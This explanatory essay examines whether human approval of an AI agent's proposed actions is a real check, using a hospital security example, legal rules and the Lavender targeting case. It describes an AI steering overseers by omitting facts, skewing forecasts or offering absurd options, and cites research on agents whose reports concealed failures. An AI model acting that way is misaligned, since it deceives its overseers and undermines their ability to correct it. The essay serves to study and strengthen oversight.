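Spending 10 seconds on each of three log entries would add 30 seconds, about a third of the estimated 93 seconds an on-duty approval takes. The engineer can skip this check when the case is clear, but then it helps only engineers who already have doubts.

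Highlighting the relevant part of the raw data may be a better compromise. In Pesapane's study, heatmaps that showed which parts of an image influenced the AI roughly halved the errors, from 36 to 18 per cent when the advice came first and from 34 to 17 when it came second. But in an earlier study, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9, a difference that chance could explain. A heatmap probably helps when it points to something that obviously isn't a tumour, and much less when it highlights the right place but the AI's conclusion is wrong.

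Making it easier to disagree may add no time to a review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If approving takes one tap, rejecting should too, because requiring a written reason only for rejections encourages tired engineers to approve.

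Offering several options does not reliably help people avoid a wrong recommendation. Shi and colleagues showed people the AI's three best answers in random order and without confidence scores, so they couldn't see which one the AI preferred. When the AI's favourite was wrong but another of its answers was right, people who picked one of the three chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time on one set of problems and 16 per cent on another. Because the order was random, it can't explain this result. Perhaps the AI's wrong favourite came with the most convincing reason.

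### Does overseeing AI wear down the overseer?

All these remedies assume that the overseer knows the work well enough to recognise a mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI erodes this knowledge, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". As the AI takes over the work, the overseer has fewer occasions to search for evidence, weigh explanations and learn what a normal case looks like, so those skills fade. The overseer is then badly prepared to handle the AI's rare failures, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

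Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. A tired overseer approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If the developer counts those approvals as successes when training the AI, the AI learns to write more such plans, which makes careful review even harder.

The evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI is suggestive but mostly indirect. Much of it comes from people who use AI to write, program or diagnose, not from people who approve its actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but less brain activity during an easier task doesn't prove that a skill is gone. They also cite programmers' own accounts of losing concentration, which are believable but aren't measurements.

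The best direct measurement comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors began using AI to find growths in the bowel. Before that, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in only 22.4 per cent of the examinations they still did without AI. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a different mix of patients, but it does measure what people can do once the help is gone, which is what the theory is about.

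DeepMind's fact-checkers are a counterexample, because they got better over several rounds of work, some of it with AI help. But they had to research each sentence themselves and couldn't just approve an answer. Perhaps overseers keep or improve their skills when they keep doing the work, and lose them when they only read the AI's account. If so, Mitchell and colleagues are right about engineers who only approve requests, but too pessimistic about those who also investigate. Mitchell and colleagues offer the feedback loop as a possibility, and nobody seems to have measured it in a deployed system.

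Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine only returns documents for a person to assess, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan that the person has to keep track of. This seems right, though it shows only that adapting is harder.

Teaching people about AI's mistakes doesn't seem to be enough. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. The researchers put serious errors into the suggestions given to some of the physicians, who scored significantly lower than those who got error-free suggestions.

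### Planted test cases and unaided practice

A hospital can check how well its overseers are doing by planting requests they should reject. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries and suggest that an overseer who misses one could be given a break, different duties or retraining. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave each of its 1,053 testers one canary. As in that experiment, the software must ensure that approving a planted request does nothing.

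Planted requests may also improve vigilance, because they make bad requests less rare. If one real request in a hundred is bad and the hospital adds five bad ones, the share of bad requests rises to nearly 6 per cent. In Wolfe's picture search, people missed 30 per cent of targets when 1 per cent of pictures contained one, and 16 per cent when 10 per cent did, so an overseer might miss noticeably fewer bad requests. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for approvals. Overseers might also reject more good requests if they expect tests.

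The main drawback of planted requests is that they lengthen the queue. Suppose that four pooled overseers are busy 80 per cent of the time, and the hospital adds one planted request for every twenty real ones. The overseers would then be busy 84 per cent of the time, and the average wait would rise from 1.5 minutes to 2.1. For a single overseer who was equally busy, the same change would add two and a half minutes to the wait. The software can avoid most of this delay by planting requests only when the queue is empty, but the overseers may then notice that tests come in quiet periods.

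Measuring one person's catch rate fairly takes many planted cases. Someone who catches nine out of ten could have a true rate from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. With 45 out of 50, the range is still about 78 to 97 per cent. Planted cases also cover only the mistakes that someone thought to plant. A hospital should stop planting them during a real attack, because an engineer who suspects a test might reject a vital request.

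Overseers can keep their skills by deciding some cases without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend doing regularly. The Polish results suggest why this might be needed. The hospital could also compare these decisions with the aided ones to learn whether its briefs improve decisions or only speed them up. In the ContextBuddy trial, people took 45 seconds longer per alert without the assistant. At that rate, sending one request in twenty to an overseer without a brief would add an average of about 2 seconds per request. But an expert who has to collect the logs by hand could need many minutes, and it would be reckless to add that delay to a request about a live intruder.

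Old cases are safer for practice. An engineer could get the logs from last month's suspected intrusion, decide what to do, and then compare that decision with the AI's recommendation and with what really happened. This doesn't delay approvals if the engineer stops as soon as a real request comes in. In the earlier pool of ten, two overseers are free on average, and they could spend part of their free time practising.

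## Whether approving an AI-framed choice is still a human decision

Suppose the engineer reads the brief at 3:07, agrees with it and approves the disconnection 90 seconds later. The hospital's records will show that a human decided. That can mean four things, and only some of them may be true of the engineer.

### Four meanings of "the human decided"

| Meaning | The engineer has it if | Someone who lacks it |
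|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | The AI can't disconnect the server without the engineer's yes | A manager who reads about the disconnection the next morning |
| Understanding | The engineer knows what the action does and why the AI proposes it | A user who approves a command they can't read |
| Power to choose otherwise | A refusal would take effect, and the engineer can afford to refuse | A junior employee whose boss punishes every refusal |
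| Independence | The engineer would have refused if the recommendation had been wrong | An overseer who approves whatever the AI recommends |

An article in The Cipher Brief describes a case, not involving AI, in which people had authority over work they didn't understand. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain American government cloud systems. Pentagon rules restricted foreigners' access, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts could have refused a change, but they were less skilled than the engineers and often didn't know what it did. In practice they approved the work without checking it.

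Understanding a brief doesn't guarantee that the engineer's decision is independent of the AI either. An engineer can follow the whole brief and still approve a bad request because the brief left something out. Engineers can also judge independently without following the AI's analysis of the logs. For example, one may refuse a request because they recognise the account described as "unfamiliar" as the supplier's.

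An approver with formal authority gives the hospital someone to hold responsible, but only the approver's independent judgment protects the hospital from the AI's mistakes. The Cipher Brief article argues that if a person can't verify what they approve, much of the responsibility moves to the people who built, tested and authorised the system. Shifting responsibility this way seems fair to the engineer, but it doesn't make the approval safer.

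### The argument against heavy framing

An AI frames a choice heavily when it supplies nearly everything the overseer knows about the case, including the options and which one to prefer. The argument that this empties the human's decision of content has four steps:

1. The AI selects the facts and options that the person sees.
2. The person has no time or means to check them.
3. The person's answer therefore depends almost entirely on the brief.
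4. Approval therefore adds no independent check.

#### Does the AI select the facts and options?

The AI usually selects what goes into the brief, and its selection can mislead people without stating anything false. Suppose the supplier emailed the hospital on Monday to announce that a technician would work on the server that night from a new account. The AI finds the email, ranks it as unimportant and leaves it out. The engineer can open all the log entries, confirm that the brief describes them accurately, and then disconnect the wards from their medication orders unnecessarily.

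The AI may also describe its own work wrongly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents gave reasons that didn't reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures.

The options offered can also mislead. Henry Kissinger joked in his memoirs about officials who offer a president three choices: nuclear war, the present policy or surrender. The hospital's AI could similarly offer to disconnect the server, shut down every computer in the building, or delete the logs and do nothing. The engineer would pick the first, and the records would show a choice among three options, though only one was reasonable. The engineer may still feel freer than if asked a yes-or-no question. The absurd options do little harm if disconnecting the server is the only sensible course, but a lot if they take the place of a better one, such as keeping the server connected to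 the wards while blocking all its other connections.

The hospital can take some of this selection away from the AI. For example, ordinary software could add the supplier's latest emails to every brief about the supplier's servers, whether or not the AI would have included them. The AI always has some control over what the engineer sees, but the hospital can decide how much.

#### How agenda control works

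Political scientists use the term "agenda control" for the power to decide which proposals people vote on and in what order. In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed how much influence it can give, using a model in which an official proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it.

Suppose that voters want a school budget of 10 million dollars and dislike overspending as much as underspending. If they reject the proposal, the budget falls to 6 million. An official who wants to spend as much as possible can propose just under 14 million. The voters will accept, because that amount is slightly closer to what they want than 6 million. If a rejection would leave the schools with only 2 million, the official can get nearly 18 million. In general, if voters want $v$ and a rejection leaves them with a smaller amount $q$, they will accept anything up to

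$$2v - q$$

The voters in this model understand the proposal, are free to reject it and vote in their own interest. The official still gets them to approve far more spending than they wanted, because nobody else can make a proposal.

If the hospital's engineer rejects the AI's proposal, the server stays connected. The worse this looks, the more drastic an action the engineer will approve. An AI that exaggerates the danger of waiting can therefore get approval for almost anything, even if it describes the action itself accurately. An overcautious forecast has the same effect, even if the AI has no bad intentions.

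If voters can amend the proposal, the official loses the advantage, because the voters can change 14 million to 10 million. An overseer can also change a request, but has to think of the change first.

The order of the votes also matters when several approvers disagree. For example, three engineers might disagree about whether to disconnect the server, block the account or phone the supplier.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
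|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | Disconnect | Block | Phone |
| Engineer 2 | Block | Phone | Disconnect |
| Engineer 3 | Phone | Disconnect | Block |

Two of the three overseers prefer disconnecting to blocking, two prefer blocking to phoning, and two prefer phoning to disconnecting. If the AI asks them to choose between two options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. Michael Levine and Charles Plott used agenda control in the 1970s when they designed the agenda for their flying club's meeting about which aircraft to buy, and the club chose the fleet the two men wanted. An approval screen can avoid the problem by showing all the options at once and asking each person to rank them.

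#### Can the person check the brief?

Checking a result can take far less work than producing it. The AI may need to search millions of log entries to find a suspicious account, but the engineer needs only one phone call to find out whether it belongs to the supplier. The Cipher Brief article overlooks this difference when it presents checking as a dilemma, in which there is little point in using the AI if the human redoes its work and little point in having the human if they don't.

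The article accepts that people can do a "sanity check" on an AI's list of military targets. They can see whether the list looks roughly as they would expect and catch mistakes that no human would make, but they can't confirm that the AI reasoned correctly from thousands of intercepted messages.

Whether the engineer can check depends on time and on access to independent information. A five-minute phone call would make a 93-second approval about four times as long, which the hospital can accept only in some cases. Access takes less time but needs preparation. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop". For the hospital, this means giving the engineer a source of information that doesn't pass through the AI, such as the supplier's night number. An engineer with ten years at the hospital also remembers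 a good deal of independent evidence, and using it takes almost no time. The premise that people can't check is therefore often true of a newcomer in a pool but much less true of someone who knows the server well.

#### Does the answer depend almost entirely on the brief?

Two copies of the hospital's longer brief could contain the same log entries, assumptions and options, but one could recommend disconnecting the server and the other phoning the supplier first. If the engineer would approve either recommendation, the decision depended on the recommendation and not on the evidence.

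When the evidence is evenly balanced, it is reasonable for the engineer to follow an adviser who is usually right. It is a failing if the evidence clearly favours one action and the engineer would still approve the other because the adviser recommended it.

People vary a lot in how much they rely on an AI's framing when they approve its actions. The university analysts in the earlier study struck out about a third of their assistant's recommended actions, so their answers depended on more than the brief. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

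#### Does approval add nothing?

Even an engineer who knows only what is in the brief may catch a mistake in it. The longer brief mentions that the supplier's backup routine copies password files and that the supplier worked under a new account in March. A reader can conclude from these facts alone that 85 per cent is too confident. The argument therefore wrongly equates depending on the brief with depending on the recommendation. A careful reader can catch bad reasoning if the brief shows the evidence behind it, but can't catch the omission of an email the brief never mentions.

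The value of an approval depends on how often the overseer refuses right and wrong requests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are wrong, and the overseer refuses half of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. The overseer then approves 50 wrong requests and 855 right ones, which lowers the share of wrong requests from 10 per cent to 5.5 per cent. If the overseer refuses 5 per cent of both kinds, the share stays at 10 per cent, and the approvals are worthless as a check even though the overseer refused 50 requests.

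So the argument holds when the brief gives only a recommendation and the overseer is hurried and doesn't know the system. It is much weaker when the brief shows its evidence, the overseer knows the system, and there is at least one source the AI didn't select.

### Three defences of relying on an AI's brief

#### Leaders have always relied on staff

Presidents rarely read raw intelligence reports, and judges often work from their clerks' memos, but people still say the president or the judge decided. An engineer who relies on an AI's brief seems to be making a decision in the same way.

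But these leaders usually have many competing advisers. A judge hears two lawyers, each of whom gains by exposing what the other left out, and the losing side can often appeal. A president hears from rival departments and reads hostile newspapers. The hospital's engineer has only the AI as an adviser, and if hundreds of hospitals use the same AI, it may leave out the same kind of fact at all of them. Leaders also learn over the years which of their staff exaggerate, while an AI's behavior may change overnight with a software update.

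Human staff don't always offer competing proposals. Under the army doctrine of completed staff work, one officer brought the commander one proposal to sign. This shows that leaders sometimes approve proposals they haven't examined, but it is hardly evidence that such approval catches mistakes. A hospital could get a competing brief from a second AI, but two AIs often make the same errors.

#### A reliable adviser needs less checking

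If an AI's recommendations were always right, every refusal would be a mistake and any time spent on approval would be wasted. The engineer could still be independent, in the sense that they would have refused a wrong recommendation, but their independence would never do any good.

Human checks can do more harm than good even when the AI is slightly less than perfect. Suppose it is wrong once in 1,000 requests, and the overseer refuses half of the wrong requests and 3 per cent of the right ones. The overseer then blocks about 60 good actions for every wrong one they stop. Even before counting the delay, the check is worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than about 60 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

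This is a good reason not to ask for approval of minor actions, but it's a weaker one for the medication server. Even after 1,000 correct recommendations in a row, the AI's true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. More importantly, a good record on ordinary nights is little evidence of how the AI will perform when an intruder has altered the logs to mislead it. Approval is meant to protect the hospital when the AI is wrong, so the AI's average accuracy can't show that approval is unnecessary.

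#### People can judge goals without checking facts

Voters can choose between lower taxes and better hospitals without auditing the national accounts. Similarly, an engineer might rely on the AI for the facts and decide only whether late insulin doses are worse than stolen records.

This defence is the most persuasive of the three. An AI might give too much weight to stopping intruders and too little to patients, and a person can make a real contribution by correcting that, even without reading the logs. The hospital's managers can also discuss these priorities during the day, so the engineer doesn't have to work them out at night.

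However, the engineer has to apply the goals to the AI's forecasts. Suppose the engineer would accept an outage of up to an hour to stop a likely intruder, and approves the action because the brief forecasts 40 minutes. If the outage actually lasts six hours, the decision was wrong even though the engineer's goals were sound. An AI with the wrong priorities could win approval by skewing the forecast, without arguing about goals. Judging goals is therefore useful, but a good decision also depends on accurate forecasts.

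### How three legal rules draw the line

Lawmakers and courts have faced the same question in lending, product safety and war.

#### Credit scores in the EU

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA answered that it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions.

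The Court rejected this defence for cases where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Producing the score was therefore itself an automated decision, which the law prohibits unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The Court also wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

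This conclusion rests on a factual finding about how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, pointed out. That makes the ruling the closest of the three rules to a test of independence. But a bank's decisions may usually match the score either because the bank follows it blindly or because the score is good and careful examination of each applicant leads to the same answer. To tell which, a court would need to know what the bank would have done with a different score.

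The ruling protects individuals, so it wouldn't apply to disconnecting a server. It might matter if the AI proposed to lock a nurse out of the hospital's systems because her log-ins looked suspicious.

#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse what the system does. These requirements cover understanding and the power to choose otherwise. The closest they come to requiring independence is the reference to automation bias, but an overseer can be alert to a bias and still give in to it. Mitchell and colleagues observe that such rules barely address whether people can realistically meet the requirements at each decision.

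Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a listed set of uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for technical standards. Article 14 may never cover the hospital's defender, because one of the Act's recitals excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the high-risk category for critical infrastructure.

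#### US policy on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive to the American armed forces, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may do so by deciding where and when to switch on an autonomous weapon, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

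The wording dates from 2012, and "appropriate" could mean a ten-minute review or a glance. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the wording has been central to the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new version for keeping the old ambiguities.

The directive also makes an exception for defending against attacks that are too fast for people to handle. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need this approval, provided they target equipment such as missiles and not people. The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't apply even to an AI that defends a military network.

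In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the phrase into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require systems to let operators intervene and to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Investigators could at least use such records to compare what the machine recommended with what the person had a chance to see.

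| Rule | What matters | Closest meaning of "the human decided" | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA ruling | How closely people follow the score | Independence | Decided in December 2023 |
| Article 14 | Whether the design lets people understand and override the system | Understanding and power to choose otherwise | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US directive | Whether the design leaves room for "appropriate" judgement | Formal authority, with some understanding | In force, but not for cyber capabilities |

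### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published a report by Yuval Abraham about Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army was said to use in Gaza. The report drew on interviews with six intelligence officers. According to an excerpt in Longreads (2024), the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists of suspected militants without examining the raw intelligence. One officer said the humans acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

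Meyer (2024) adds in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* that Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at one point listed up to 37,000 people. The unnamed officers said the army knew the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. Meyer's magazine, *Fortune*, could not verify their accounts.

The army denied the central claims. Its statement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that the database was not a list of people eligible for attack, and that the army's directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

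These accounts conflict directly about what Lavender was. They conflict less about the review, because an army can require independent examinations and its officers can still skip them under pressure. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, suggests that if the reviews were as hurried as reported, the likely causes were automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. Without access to the army's records, outsiders can't tell how often officers followed the directives.

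The case is hard partly because 20 seconds isn't always too short. An officer who had investigated the same person for weeks might need only that long to confirm a decision. The reported review was so poor because officers checked only that the target was male, which could not reveal the mistake if Lavender had wrongly marked a man. With 37,000 names and a 10 per cent error rate, roughly 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, and the check could have saved only the women among them. The officers who approved those names would have had formal authority and perhaps the power to refuse, but almost no independence.

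Human speed limits don't explain such a short review either. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At 10 minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, which 40 officers on eight-hour shifts could finish in under three weeks. An army can also verify a person's identity days before a strike and leave only their location and the presence of bystanders to check in the last minutes. If the officers' account is right, the army chose to approve more targets than its people could examine. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports a stronger claim by the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who argue that the point of such systems, as described, is to find more targets and not to choose them more carefully.

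### The reversal test

An organisation can measure how independently approvers judge requests by secretly varying the AI's recommendations in a drill. Planting bad requests measures how often approvers catch mistakes, but the result also depends on how hard the planted cases are. A reversal test avoids this problem by giving different approvers the same case with different recommendations.

The hospital would start with old cases whose right answer it now knows. For each case, the AI would write one brief recommending the right action and another recommending a wrong one, using the same evidence and equally polished reasons. Each brief would need its own reasons, because changing only the last line would make the brief contradict itself, and attentive overseers would notice. Software would assign the versions at random, and no overseer would see the same case twice. Overseers would know that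 there are drills but not which requests are drills, and their answers to drills would not affect real servers.

The influence of the recommendation is then the difference between two shares:

$$S = P(\text{right action} \mid \text{right recommendation}) - P(\text{right action} \mid \text{wrong recommendation})$$

If overseers choose the right action 90 per cent of the time when the AI recommends it and 60 per cent when the AI recommends something else, $S$ is 30 percentage points. An $S$ of 0 means that the recommendation had no effect, and an $S$ of 100 means that it determined every choice. As a rough comparison, the least experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment would score 60 and the most experienced 36, although they saw the right and wrong suggestions on different images.

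A third version with no recommendation would show whether the AI's advice helps or harms on balance. If unaided overseers are right 85 per cent of the time, a right recommendation raises their accuracy by 5 points and a wrong one lowers it by 25. The advice then helps on balance only if the AI is right in more than five cases out of six.

The hospital shouldn't aim for an $S$ of 0, because sensible people do take advice. Suppose the evidence makes an intruder three times as likely as maintenance, and the AI has been right 19 times for every time it was wrong. If the AI recommends treating the case as maintenance, the combined odds are 19 to 3 in favour of maintenance. A rational engineer would follow the AI here and do badly on the test. A fair test of independence needs evidence that is stronger than the AI's record. If the evidence favours an intruder by 100 to 1, the odds are still about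 5 to 1 for an intruder after the AI recommends maintenance, and an engineer who follows the AI anyway isn't weighing the evidence.

The same drill can test for omissions and bad options as well.

| What the drill changes | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The recommendation and the reasons for it | How far people follow the AI against the evidence |
| One decisive fact, missing from the brief but easy to find | Whether people look beyond the brief |
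| The best option, replaced by an absurd one | Whether people propose an option of their own |

A small hospital would struggle to get precise results alone. With 100 answers for each version, the 30-point difference in the example has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. With 20, the margin is about 25 points. A pool of 20 overseers who each judge ten cases would provide 200 answers in total and take each person about 15 minutes. The real margin would be somewhat wider, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

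The average can also hide large differences between overseers. An $S$ of 30 might mean that the AI sways everyone a little, or that three in ten always follow it while the others never do. In the second case, the hospital can retrain the overseers who always follow it or send the riskiest requests to their colleagues.

Banks could run a similar test to find out how the SCHUFA ruling applies to them, by giving loan officers invented applications that are identical except for the credit score. If officers refused every application with a low score, however strong the rest of it was, they would be adding nothing to the score. If they often approved strong applicants with low scores, they would be making their own decisions, even if they agreed with the score in nearly every real case.
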